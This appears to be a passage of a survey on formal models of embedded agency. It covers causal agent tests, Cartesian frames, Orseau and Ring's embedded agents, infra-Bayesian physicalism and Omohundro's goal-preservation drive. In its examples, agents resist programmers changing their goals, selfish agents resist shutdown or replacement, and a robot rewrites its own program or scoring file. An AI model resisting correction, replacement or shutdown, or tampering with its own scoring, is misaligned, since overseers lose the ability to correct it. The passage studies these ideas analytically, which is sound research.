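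*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) accepts that agency is relative and denies that this makes it an arbitrary effect of the observer. It offers a formal definition within a framework of its own. The modeller first declares what counts as outside, which coarse labels count as objects, how far ahead to look, and which policy maintains the system. Relative to those choices, a system is an agent if three things hold:

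- there are states from which it can keep itself within safe limits;
- its labels stay stable over the chosen period;
- its actions can make a difference to the outside within the chosen time.

The cleaning robot can do almost nothing to the floor in a tenth of a second but a great deal in an hour, so it may fail the last condition on the shorter horizon and pass on the longer one. The two results are consistent because the definition supports comparisons only between systems for which the modeller has made matching choices.

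### A causal test for agents

Rather than assume an agent from the start, Kenton and colleagues propose that a system counts as an agent when it would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and finding it is worth 1. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability

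0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30.

In the causal model, the mouse's choice D affects its position X, which affects the utility U. Kenton and colleagues give each of these three ordinary variables a mechanism variable, which describes how the ordinary variable's value is determined. The mechanism is the mouse's decision rule for D, the slipperiness p for X, and the cheese probability q for U. The test is to change one mechanism at a time and check whether the others change.

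1. Change q from 0.9 to 0.1 and leave p alone. Going left now finds the cheese with probability 0.70, so a mouse that knows about the change goes left. The decision rule responds to the cheese.
2. Restore q and change p from 0.75 to 0.25. The mouse now usually slides the wrong way, so going left again gives 0.70 and the mouse switches. The decision rule responds to the ice.
3. Cut the link from position to utility, so that where the mouse ends up makes no difference to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. Utility has no further effects to cut, so the response to the cheese passes this check.
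4. Restore that link and cut the one from choice to position. The mouse's choice now affects nothing, and it stops responding to the cheese as well. It had been adapting because of what its choice brings about.

A link that passes both checks, like the one from the cheese to the decision rule, is a terminal link. The algorithm labels a variable a decision if a terminal link leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out of it. Here it finds one agent, which chooses D to increase U.

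The mouse has to be able to learn about each change. One way to allow this is to repeat the trial many times with the new ice or the new cheese in place and see what the mouse settles on. If the change is made in only a single trial, after the mouse has settled, we can't tell whether it would adapt.

Under five assumptions, Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds exactly the right decisions and utilities and assigns them to the right agents. One assumption is that every agent plays its best response to each change. Another is that no two agents share a utility. If a human and a robot assistant both pursue the human's preferences, the algorithm merges them into a single agent.

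Whether a machine counts as an agent under this test depends on whether the model includes the process that made it. Suppose someone rebuilds a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat still switches the device on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the policy it produces, once frozen, generally is not. They regard this as an insight because simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them.

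The choice of variables matters even when everyone agrees on the facts. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer someone builds from it, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
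| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If a modeller leaves out a decision, the algorithm treats the variables that decision directly affects as decisions, and if a modeller leaves out a utility, it treats the variables that directly affect that utility as utilities. In the third row, a thermometer that was a means to correct readings has become the goal.

Some models are nevertheless wrong, even when the modeller has a choice of frames. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those predictions to pick an action. When the model includes all the variables, the test identifies two agents, an actor that maximises the critic's rating and a critic that minimises its prediction error. A coarser model contains one agent that maximises reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate. They reject a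 model in which the critic is the only agent and the actor is just a mechanism, because it implies that the system is not trying to influence its reward, when in an ordinary sense it is. Experiments on the system could show that this model is mistaken, which is good evidence against reading "arbitrary" in the stronger sense.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the test. It points out that, in an example with the same causal structure as the mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent only if the modeller includes the mechanism variables, although the models with and without them are essentially the same. It proposes a measure that works in ordinary causal models and gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no. The objection also bears on the second premise of Abel and colleagues, since part of the frame-dependence they cite may come from one particular definition.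 The proposed measure would remove the dependence on mechanism variables, though the modeller would still have to choose the ordinary ones.

### Agents as rows of a matrix

Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames treats the boundary between agent and environment as movable. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives two reasons for this: traditional models take the agent and the environment as primitives with a simple, stable relation between input and output, and they assume one particular way of dividing the world into variables.

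Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame over a set W of possible worlds as

C = (A, E, ·)

where A is the set of options the agent can choose from, E is the set of states the environment can be in, and a · e is the world that results from option a in state e. One can write a small frame as a matrix with the agent's options as rows, the environment's states as columns, and a world in each cell.

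Suppose the cleaning robot chooses whether to vacuum or park, and whether to use its arm to type an edit to the control program. The environment determines whether the terminal is locked. Each world specifies whether the floor is clean and whether the computer holds the old or new code.

| | Terminal unlocked | Terminal locked |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum, type | clean, new | clean, old |
| Vacuum, don't type | clean, old | clean, old |
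| Park, type | dirty, new | dirty, old |
| Park, don't type | dirty, old | dirty, old |

Garrabrant (2020), in slides also titled *Cartesian Frames*, uses a set S of worlds, such as all those with a clean floor, to define what an agent can bring about.

- The agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S.
- The agent can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- The agent controls S if it can do both.

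The robot controls whether the floor is clean, because the second row is clean throughout and the fourth is dirty throughout. It does not control the code. It can keep the code old by not typing, but it cannot ensure that the code becomes new, because every row contains "old" in the locked column.

Externalising moves some of the agent's choices into the environment. If each of the agent's options is a pair (x, y) and the environment's state is z, the operation regroups them:

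(x, y) against z becomes x against (y, z)

The world that results from x, y and z does not change. Garrabrant and colleagues compare externalising to taking one player's view of a team, with the teammates as part of the environment. If we externalise the robot's arm, the agent can choose only between vacuuming and parking.

| | Types, unlocked | Types, locked | Doesn't type, unlocked | Doesn't type, locked |
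|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | clean, new | clean, old | clean, old | clean, old |
| Park | dirty, new | dirty, old | dirty, old | dirty, old |

The same eight outcomes appear, but the agent's abilities have changed. It still controls the floor, but it can no longer ensure that the code stays old, and it cannot prevent the code from staying old either, because each row now contains worlds with old code and worlds with new code. The environment now determines whether the edit happens. Three of the columns are identical, and Garrabrant and colleagues treat frames that differ only in duplicate rows or columns as equivalent. Merging the identical columns leaves the environment with two states, one in which the code changes and one in which it doesn't.

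Committing makes an agent smaller in a different way: the agent gives up some of its options, and the environment stays the same. If the robot commits to never typing, the two rows with typing disappear and the new code appears nowhere in the matrix. Garrabrant and colleagues call the agent of the reduced frame a subagent of the original, and use this relation to model one agent before and after a commitment. They prove that every subagent results from a commitment followed by externalising, where either step may leave the frame unchanged. An edit that permanently disabled the robot's arm would fit the idea of a commitment, but one that gave the robot a new ability would not, because it would add rows.

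The level of detail in the worlds also matters. If their descriptions include only the state of the floor, "vacuum, type" and "vacuum, don't type" have the same outcomes in both columns. Merging these duplicate rows removes the edit as a separate option, so the modeller cannot ask whether the robot would rewrite itself. Leaving out a variable can hide a decision from the causal test for much the same reason.

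Within any one frame, agent and environment are formally separate and the agent chooses freely. This separation belongs only to the frame, because the worlds in its cells contain the robot along with everything else. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) describes a Cartesian frame as a dualistic division of a world in which the agent is still embedded. The theory in this form has no probabilities and no developed account of utility, which Garrabrant and colleagues list as work to be done. It can show that the robot is able to keep its old code but not predict whether it would want to.

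### Three boundaries around the robot

Suppose the terminal is unlocked and the robot types a command that replaces its control program. The choice of boundary between agent and environment changes the description of this edit, but not how clean the floors end up.

If we draw the boundary around this morning's control program, the computer, the arm and the scoring file all belong to the environment. Typing the command is then an action on the outside world, like knocking over a bucket. As in the standard model, the new program is part of the environment and does not count as a successor. The old program can still have a reason to make the edit if the environment, with the new program in it, will keep the floor cleaner than the old program could. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in whose model the environment runs the agent's program, remark that the boundary may blur after the first step.

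**If the modeller draws the boundary around the robot and its computer**, the edit takes place inside the agent, where one part changes another. Koch would call this self-modification, and the agent still exists afterwards. But its policy has not changed, since the computer still runs whatever program it holds. To show the edit as a change of policy, the modeller needs something like the named policies of Everitt and colleagues.

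The choice of boundary can also change the result of Kenton and colleagues' causal test. Suppose someone permanently swaps the cables of the left and right wheels. A control program that never learns keeps sending the same commands, so by itself it fails the test. The robot and computer together could pass if the robot would respond to the swap by logging in and correcting its steering routine. In that case, the system's ability to edit its own code is part of what makes it an agent.

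The boundary can also enclose the robot, the computer and the technicians who maintain them. This larger system passes the test more easily, because the technicians would fix the steering if the robot didn't. Edits by the robot and edits by a technician are both internal changes, so the model need not distinguish them. This boundary may be acceptable for predicting how clean the building will be, but it is a poor choice for studying whether people can stop the robot from rewriting itself, because it treats the people and the robot as parts of the same agent.

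To ask that question, one can split the larger system again, this time with the technicians as the agent, deciding whether to lock the terminal. Their frame is the first matrix transposed, with the two columns as their options and the robot's four choices as the states of their environment. The technicians can ensure that the code stays old by locking the terminal. They cannot ensure that it becomes new, because the robot may decide not to type even if the terminal is unlocked. The robot was in the same position in its own frame, so the edit happens only if the technicians leave the terminal unlocked and the robot types.

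## Models in which the environment contains and runs the agent

Every description so far has kept some agent separate from its environment, wherever the modeller draws the boundary. In 2011 and 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published models that remove this separation one part at a time. They start from AIXI, whose program, memory and processor are all outside the environment. In their last model, the agent begins as a string of bits inside the environment, and the environment does all the computing under its own laws.

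| What the environment can do | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|
| Read the agent's code | Changes to the code, the memory, the processor |
| Read and write the code | The memory and the processor |
| Alter the memory | The code and the processor |
| Read and write both code and memory | The processor |
| Compute the agent | Nothing |

### Code that the environment can read or write

If the building's security software can read the robot's program file, it can respond to the program itself as well as to the robot's actions. For example, it could lock the lift against any robot running an outdated version. A dualistic environment receives only actions, so it must respond identically to two programs that send the same commands.

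Read access is enough for a negative result about reinforcement learners. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that none of them is asymptotically as good as every other agent in all such environments, meaning as good in the long run. The argument takes three steps:

1. Pick any learner π.
2. Build an environment that holds a copy of π's code and compares it with the code of whatever agent it meets.
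3. Let it pay a reward of 0 at every step if the two match, and 1 at every step if they don't.

In that environment, π never catches up with any other program, even one that leaves the robot standing still. Since π can be any learner, every learner has an environment in which all the others outperform it.

A dualistic environment can also be unfair. For example, it might never reward an agent whose first action is to vacuum. But it would treat every program that vacuums first the same way, so an agent loses reward only because of how it behaves. In Orseau and Ring's environment, no behaviour or improvement in learning helps the agent.

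The argument depends on identifying the learner with its initial program, which the environment can record at the start and use to penalize the robot from then on. If the environment checked only the program now running, a self-editing robot could change one irrelevant line and start earning 1. The result also does not rule out an agent that is best on average, as AIXI is in the dualistic setting. An environment that singles out a long program usually needs a long description, so a preference for simple hypotheses gives it little weight.

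In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) also let the environment write to the agent's code. They call this assumption "mortality", because an environment that can overwrite a program can destroy it. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, only the agent determines its next policy, whereas here a technician or a burst pipe can also change it.

### Memory that the environment can alter

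AIXI has a perfect record of its history, but the robot relies on a log on the computer in the cupboard, which somebody could edit. Orseau and Ring study this problem separately in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), where the environment can replace the agent's memory but cannot change its code.

They call a memory true if, at step t, it holds t − 1 pairs of action and percept, one for each earlier step, and consists of the previous memory plus a single new pair. They call any other memory counterfeit.

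The agent can expose some counterfeits by replaying its own policy. If the log records that the robot turned west after a history for which its policy prescribes east, the log is false. But a careful forger can get past this check:

1. Let the robot act for ten steps and record them truthfully.
2. Delete the last five pairs, and change the percept in the last pair that remains.
3. Start again.

At the moment of the forgery, the log contains no actions after the altered percept, so nothing in the log conflicts with it. The robot's later actions will take the false percept into account. After a hundred rounds, the robot has gone through about 1,000 steps and remembers 500, which include a hundred false percepts.

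A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps. Orseau and Ring argue that even with one, some environments can deceive a reinforcement learner any number of times, because it stops exploring and the environment can then compute the actions it would have taken in a false history. An agent that seeks accurate predictions has the same weakness. One that seeks knowledge, by choosing actions that rule out hypotheses as fast as possible, seems to be safe after finitely many deceptions because nothing can consistently predict what it will do. Orseau and Ring don't prove these claims, and they admit a gap in the last argument, since an environment might systematically transform a genuine history into a different, equally consistent one. Encrypting the log would help only in environments that let the agent write to its own memory.

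Alterable memory also changes which policies can be optimal. Suppose a robot can go east or west, and the environment records which way it goes at the second step. From then on, the environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot goes the other way. Otherwise it gives no reward and resets the robot's memory to the same state as before. A deterministic robot always does the same thing in the same state, so it never gets the reward. A robot that tosses a coin gets an average reward of 1/2 per step. (With n equally likely actions the average is 1 − 1/n. Orseau and Ring print 1/n, which is correct only when n is 2, but the error doesn't affect the conclusion.) AIXI is deterministic, which doesn't reduce its reward in the dualistic setting.

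An agent designed with all this in mind can't be sure what it has done, or even how many steps have passed. It has only its present memory m, and has to ask which environments would have produced it. For an agent that merely watches, Orseau and Ring propose

P(m) = Σ w(q) × (the total weight of the steps at which q produces m)

where the sum runs over environments q, w(q) is the prior weight of q, and the weights of the steps add up to 1, with earlier steps counting for more. Take step weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An environment that always produces m then contributes its full prior weight, while one that produces m only at the third step contributes an eighth of it.

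Once the agent acts, the calculation could regress forever. The agent's earlier actions depend on what it remembered then, which it no longer knows, and its later actions depend on memories it doesn't have yet. Orseau and Ring stop the regress by averaging over every sequence of actions the agent might have taken. They suspect there may be no canonical way to assign the probabilities this average requires.

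### Code and memory inside, processor outside

A space-embedded agent has both its code and its memory in the environment. At each step its current policy produces an action and a candidate for the next policy. The environment receives both and returns a percept along with the policy that will actually run next, which may or may not be the candidate. In simplified notation, the value function becomes

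V(πₜ, h) = E[γₜu(h′) + V(πₜ₊₁, h′)]

where γₜ is the weight of step t. Unlike in the standard equation, the policy on the right is whichever one the environment leaves in place, so a program that makes the robot turn in circles lowers the value of the action that installs it.

Separate channels for actions and percepts are now redundant, because the environment can write an image directly into the agent's memory and read commands from it. Orseau and Ring rewrite the equation so that the agent and environment take turns modifying one shared block of memory.

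In this model, an agent can in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. AIXI and Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel machine can't. One could add a protocol that lets outsiders submit new code to a Gödel machine along with a proof, but Orseau and Ring remark that this allows only a restricted kind of outside change.

The processor, though, is still an idealized device outside the environment. It returns the result of any computation instantly and can even run policies that no computer could. A space-embedded robot could therefore do a million years' worth of planning between two movements while its environment stayed the same.

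### The environment computes the agent

For a space-time-embedded agent, the environment does this work as well. Orseau and Ring's final definition has two lines:

π* = the π₁ of at most l bits with the highest V(π₁)

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜu(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

The sum runs over every possible πₜ. The symbols have these meanings:

- π₁ is the initial program, the bits that the designers write into the environment before anything happens.
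- l is the largest number of bits they are prepared to write.
- πₜ, for later steps, is the content of the part of the environment that the analyst is watching. It starts from the agent but need not remain a program.
- ρ is the probability of the next content given all the earlier ones. It expresses what the designers believe about the world, including how the world executes programs.
- γₜ is the weight of step t, and the weights add up to 1.
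- u is the utility of the whole sequence of contents so far.
- V is the expected weighted sum of future utility, and π* is the best initial program.

This model has no actions or percepts. In AIXI's calculation the agent picks the best action at every step, whereas here someone picks the initial program once, in the first line, and ρ determines the rest. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that define the initial program, such as the programmers, exercise genuine choice. They add that programmers are part of the environment too.

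Without the length limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only to the program the designers write, which may grow afterwards. Earlier theories of agents with limited resources, such as Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, have to specify how long a program may compute before it must act. The new equation needs no separate limit on computing time because it already accounts for the effects of delay. If the robot's program takes an hour to choose a route, ρ predicts an hour of settling dust, which lowers the score u assigns. Similarly, a program scores higher for adding memory to its own computer if that leads to cleaner floors later.

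The utility function is also now part of the analysis, and the best program need not contain a copy of it. For example, the designers' utility function u may reward clean floors, while the best program of l bits is a set of cleaning routines with no scoring file. If the program does have a scoring file, that file is just bits in the environment. If the robot overwrites the file and stops cleaning, u still gives the neglected floor a low score, so the edit counts as a bad outcome. Scoring outcomes with u determines which initial program the designers should prefer, but not what some other program would do once it was running or whether that program would protect its own scoring file.

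Orseau and Ring illustrate the model with a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state based on its old state and those of its eight neighbours. The initial program is a pattern in a small square, so a 100-bit limit would allow a ten-by-ten square. Some part of this pattern is the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps its shape, and 0 otherwise.

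Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. Suppose a bare heart has a one in ten chance of being destroyed at each step, so it lasts ten steps on average. If another initial pattern uses some of its cells to deflect gliders and cuts the chance to one in fifty, its heart lasts fifty steps on average, and that pattern is the better agent. Given enough cells, the best pattern may have to learn about the gliders and respond to them intelligently, although none of its cells has to represent the goal of survival.

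The heart may also drift away from the original square. The analyst can still follow it, because after the first step πₜ can cover as much of the grid as the utility function needs, even all of it. The utility could also be the number of live cells on the whole grid, which doesn't refer to the agent at all. For the cleaning robot, u can therefore score the floors themselves, even though the designers write only a file on one computer.

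Since agent and environment may merge after the first step, the model does not specify where the agent is at step 1,000. Orseau and Ring list this among the questions their framework lets people discuss. They also set aside the puzzle of how an agent can reason about its own reasoning. Their definition compares the results of whole programs, so the best program handles self-reference only as far as doing so improves its result. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) returns to that puzzle with a similar model, for agents that require a proof before they approve a change to themselves.

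### Whether the model assumes too little

Wyeth and Hutter agree that this model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but because it assumes so little, they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence.

The definition allows a ρ under which the environment immediately erases the initial program and then continues in the same way whatever the program was. Every program then has the same value, so a string of zeros is an optimal agent. Any conclusion about the best program, such as whether it plans, remembers or guards its code, therefore has to come from added assumptions about ρ and u.

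Orseau had answered similar complaints in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some people worried that a theory about blocks of bits loses the essence of agency, which is to deal with inputs and outputs. He answered that the traditional framework is no more selective, since it also counts a stone as an agent that ignores its inputs and always outputs the same value. He added that in the real world, too, an AI that spreads itself over many machines would be hard to identify as a single entity. To the complaint that the new framework is too hard to use, he replied that the real world is to blame.

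These replies defend the model's realism, which Wyeth and Hutter don't dispute. Orseau and Ring come close to conceding the point that Wyeth and Hutter do raise. In their 2012 paper, they admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". The one fact about our universe that they say a better ρ should reflect is that intelligent patterns can last for a long time, partly because skulls protect them. They also grant that for narrow AI their framework may be a step back from Russell's, because it hides the loop of action and percept and makes an agent's actions harder to reason about.

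Orseau still sees a place for the dualistic model. An agent in that model can predict that an anvil will crush its body, provided that the body is part of the environment and nothing can affect the brain. The robot doesn't meet the second condition, because its brain can be affected at the terminal.

### Embedded agents with limited capacity

Lewandowski and colleagues add some of the missing assumptions. They note that earlier work on embedded versions of AIXI did not consider how an agent should learn when its capacity is limited. They require the environment to be able to simulate any algorithm and to be local, meaning that the same rule applies everywhere and each cell's next state depends on finitely many cells. The Game of Life meets both conditions.

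The agent has a boundary because the environment's rules are local. Predicting one cell of the Game of Life one step ahead requires the states of that cell and its 8 neighbours, and predicting it two steps ahead requires the states of that cell and the 24 cells around it. Similarly, everything that can affect a finite region over a given number of steps lies within a finite zone around it. The agent is a finite region with an input area, an output area, an internal state and rules for updating them. Because the internal state is finite, there are always sequences of inputs and outputs that the agent can't produce, however large it is.

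In place of an arbitrary u, Lewandowski and colleagues propose an objective that they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

K is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence, and "future" and "past" refer to the agent's own inputs and outputs. If a robot's next thousand moves take 400 bits to describe from scratch but 100 bits given the record of its past, its interactivity is 400 − 100 = 300 bits. A robot that circles one desk forever scores close to zero because its future is simple, and so does one that moves at random, because its past doesn't help predict its future.

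They prove that an agent's capacity bounds its maximum interactivity. No program can compute K in general, so in practice they use prediction errors instead. The score is then the total error the agent would make if it stopped learning now, minus the total error it makes if it keeps learning. If those are 4 and 1, the score is 3. An agent that freezes its predictor makes the same errors in both cases and scores 0. This objective therefore favours an agent that keeps changing itself, at least in the sense of revising its parameters, and treats failing to change as a failure.

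In their experiment, an agent observed only its own actions and tried to stay interactive. Deep networks with a nonlinear activation function soon failed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Deep linear networks stayed interactive by producing a slowly changing wave of actions, and their interactivity increased greatly with depth and slightly with width.

This model leads to more definite conclusions than Orseau and Ring's, but it fixes the agent's goal. Lewandowski and colleagues call their claim that interactivity measures the capability for continual adaptation a speculative, philosophical thesis. An agent that maximises interactivity has no particular reason to do a task such as cleaning floors. The experiment had no outside world, so it can't show how interactivity would combine with an objective that concerns one.

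### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Orseau and Ring at first locate the agent in a block of memory. In their 2021 theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel instead identify the agent with a computation, which may run in one place, in several or in none. The theory rests on a view that *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes as computationalist metaphysics, according to which a thing exists if the universe runs a particular computation somewhere, in any way.

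The other half of the name comes from infra-Bayesianism. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview, Kosoy explains that she and her colleagues devised it for learners that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. An embedded agent is always in that position. In this theory it works with a set of probability distributions where an ordinary Bayesian has one, and judges each policy by its worst expected loss over the set. (Loss is a score to keep low, like utility with the sign reversed.)

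A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world. An operation called the bridge transform uses this belief to determine which computations the universe runs. The universe counts as running a program to the extent that physical facts depend on the program's output.

Suppose a program answers "vacuum" or "park" on some input, and the floor would be clean with probability 0.9 if the answer is "vacuum" and 0.2 if it is "park". The two distributions overlap by 0.3, so the transform allows a probability of at most 0.3 that nothing in the universe runs the program. If the floor were equally likely to be clean either way, that probability could be as high as 1. This comparison only makes sense if the agent treats the program's answer as open. Otherwise, every program with a known output would count as running everywhere. This is one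 reason the theory needs sets of distributions.

The agent locates itself in the world by working out on which inputs the universe runs the agent's code. It doesn't need to know which computer is "its" computer. If an identical robot on the next floor has had the same experiences, one computation is running in two places, and the theory works without a boundary around either body.

Loss depends only on the outputs of programs and on which computations the universe runs. A selfish agent cares about the runs of its own code. An agent that cares about floors needs a program that simulates floors, and, roughly speaking, a clean floor exists if the universe runs the computation that simulates one. The designers don't have to redefine the loss when the physical description changes from one hypothesis to another, say from tiles to atoms.

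A strange consequence is the monotonicity principle, that running more computations can never increase the loss if the outputs of programs stay fixed. This is because the bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a computation but never that it doesn't, since a closer look at the physics might always reveal it. Suppose a designer sets the loss at 5 if a certain unpleasant computation does not run and 8 if it does. The agent can't rule the computation out and judges by the worst case, so it counts the loss as 8 either way and gains nothing by preventing the computation.

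For a selfish agent, then, death is the worst possible outcome and further copies of itself can do no harm. As Kosoy and Appel observe, this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. If the cleaning robot is selfish and replaces its program, so that its old code no longer runs anywhere, the theory assumes the worst about the rest of the old program's life. The robot therefore has no reason to accept even a better cleaner as its replacement, although it could if its loss depended on the floors instead.

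The objection is that many people can imagine a world so bad that an empty one would be better, and the principle rules out that judgement. Kosoy regards this as the strongest objection to the theory. She and Appel suggested several replies. Humans may not be perfect physicalists. A person who seems to prefer death to some outcome may be giving weight to the chance that death is not the end. Or one might accept the principle, odd as it is. They also considered changing the mathematics to remove the principle, but under the simple change they examined, a more detailed description of the same world could make the agent's conclusions less informative, which they want to avoid. A year later, every solution Kosoy knew of still required accepting something philosophically strange.

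*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents new mathematical definitions that remove the requirement, which it describes as the biggest limitation of the original. If these definitions are sound, a designer could specify a selfish robot that considers some futures worse than the end of its own program. Such a robot could have a reason to let a successor take over.

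## Which utility function judges a proposed change

A robot deciding whether to hand its computer to a successor has to score the future in which the successor acts. It could use the utility function in its scoring file now, or the one the file will contain after the edit. The best-known argument about self-modifying agents assumes that they use the present function. Formal work on that argument describes some agents that don't, and others that do but have no reason to protect it.

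### The argument for goal preservation

Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he means tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is a tendency to protect the utility function from modification. His talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), contains the steps of the argument, which come to four premises and a conclusion:

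1. The system has a goal and picks the actions most likely to accomplish it.
2. Its possible actions include changing its own software, and it can predict how such a change would affect its later behaviour.
3. A change to the utility function alters all later behaviour, usually in ways that serve the old goal less well.
4. The system compares the futures with and without the change by the goal it has now.
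5. It therefore expects the change to turn out badly, and avoids it.

Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gave it the goal of burning books, it would spend the rest of its existence working against its original goal. The argument also applies to changes that other people try to make. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a robot built to win chess games resists a programmer who wants it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

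The argument that a system will protect its utility function assumes that it has one, but designers may leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. Omohundro expects such a system to make its goals explicit. If it can plan ahead, it will realise that its later versions will also modify themselves, and that those modifications will serve its present goals only if it has made those goals clear. He also expects it to remove inconsistencies. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste energy. By a theorem of economics, an agent that avoids all such losses behaves as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. The theorem doesn't determine which utility function a system with inconsistent goals will arrive at, so the argument for preservation applies only once the system has settled on one.

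Premise 4 needs to be stated, even though it can look obvious, because a machine judges a change of goal by its present goal only if its designers built it to calculate that way, and they could have built it differently. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine a machine that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Since it has not switched yet, it compares the two goals by which one leads to more paperclips, and it will probably keep its old goal. But the fact that it has not switched yet doesn't guarantee that it will use this criterion.

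Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because the utility function is physically stored in the world. First, a utility function can refer to its own storage. For example, an agent that wants the stored function to have the value zero for as long as possible does best by overwriting it. Second, storage can take a lot of resources, so an agent might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use. Third, an agent in a conflict might add a term that values revenge, even revenge that leaves it worse off, and show it to an opponent, who would then believe the threat. Omohundro credits this last case to Carl Shulman and finds it the most interesting.

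An agent may also accept a new goal under pressure. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to add a marketer's products to its goals, and that a defeated military system would prefer a modified utility function to destruction. Both systems still use their present goals to decide, and they accept the change because they expect to achieve less of those goals if they refuse.

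### A model with a replaceable utility function

Everitt and colleagues set out to formalise Omohundro's argument and find where it fails. In the utility-modification version of their model, each action pairs a world action with the utility function for the next step:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁)

The successor acts optimally for uₜ₊₁, and an agent that leaves its utility function alone picks uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. The history records each choice:

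h = ǎ₁u₂e₁ǎ₂u₃e₂ …

Deleting the utility functions from this record leaves only what happened in the world:

ȟ = ǎ₁e₁ǎ₂e₂ …

These two records make the assumption of modification-independence exact. A belief or utility function f satisfies it if, for any two histories h and k,

f(h) = f(k) whenever ȟ = ǩ

Suppose the cleaning robot vacuums the same corridors and sees the same images in two histories, but in one of them it also rewrites its scoring file every night. A modification-independent utility function gives both histories the same score.

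No utility function in the model can therefore penalize an edit as such. A designer could instead have subtracted utility for every edit, which Everitt and colleagues describe as an easy way to prevent dangerous ones. They prefer not to, because some edits are useful. For example, an agent might save computing time by switching to a new program that behaves almost identically. It would be hard to write a penalty that spares only the useful edits. If an agent in their model still avoids harmful edits, it must do so because of how it evaluates its future.

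The assumption also removes Omohundro's exceptions. A goal about the contents of the scoring file is not modification-independent. If an opponent reads the file and backs down only when it contains a threat, the agent's percepts depend on the edit, so its belief would have to depend on the edit too. Shortening the utility function to save storage brings no benefit, because every agent in the model acts optimally for its utility function, however long that function is.

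### Three value functions

Everitt and colleagues define three agents by changing the standard value function in one or two places:

Hedonistic: V(π, h) = E[u_next(h′) + γV(π, h′)]

Ignorant: V(π, h) = E[u_now(h′) + γV(π, h′)]

Realistic: V(π, h) = E[u_now(h′) + γV(π_next, h′)]

As before, h′ is the history h followed by the next action and percept. The utility function u_now is the one the agent has when it does the calculation, and it stays the same however far ahead the agent looks. The utility function u_next is the one the latest action installs, so it can differ from step to step. The policy π_next chooses the agent's actions after the edit.

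The numbers in this example are invented. The discount factor is 0.9, and careful cleaning scores 0.6 per step, for a discounted total of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The robot can overwrite its scoring file with a line that returns 1 for every history. If it does, its first world action will be unchanged, but its successor will neglect the floors and score only 0.1 per step by the old file.

The hedonistic agent scores every step by the new file, so it values overwriting at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The ignorant agent scores every step by the old file and assumes that its old policy will go on cleaning, so it values overwriting at 6. The realistic agent also uses the old file, but it foresees that its successor will neglect the cleaning. It counts 0.6 for the first step and 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 for the successor's work, which it discounts by 0.9, so the total is 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

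| Agent | Utility function it uses | Policy it expects | Value of keeping the file | Value of overwriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | New | Old | 6 | 10 | Overwrites |
| Ignorant | Old | Old | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Old | New | 6 | 1.5 | Refuses |

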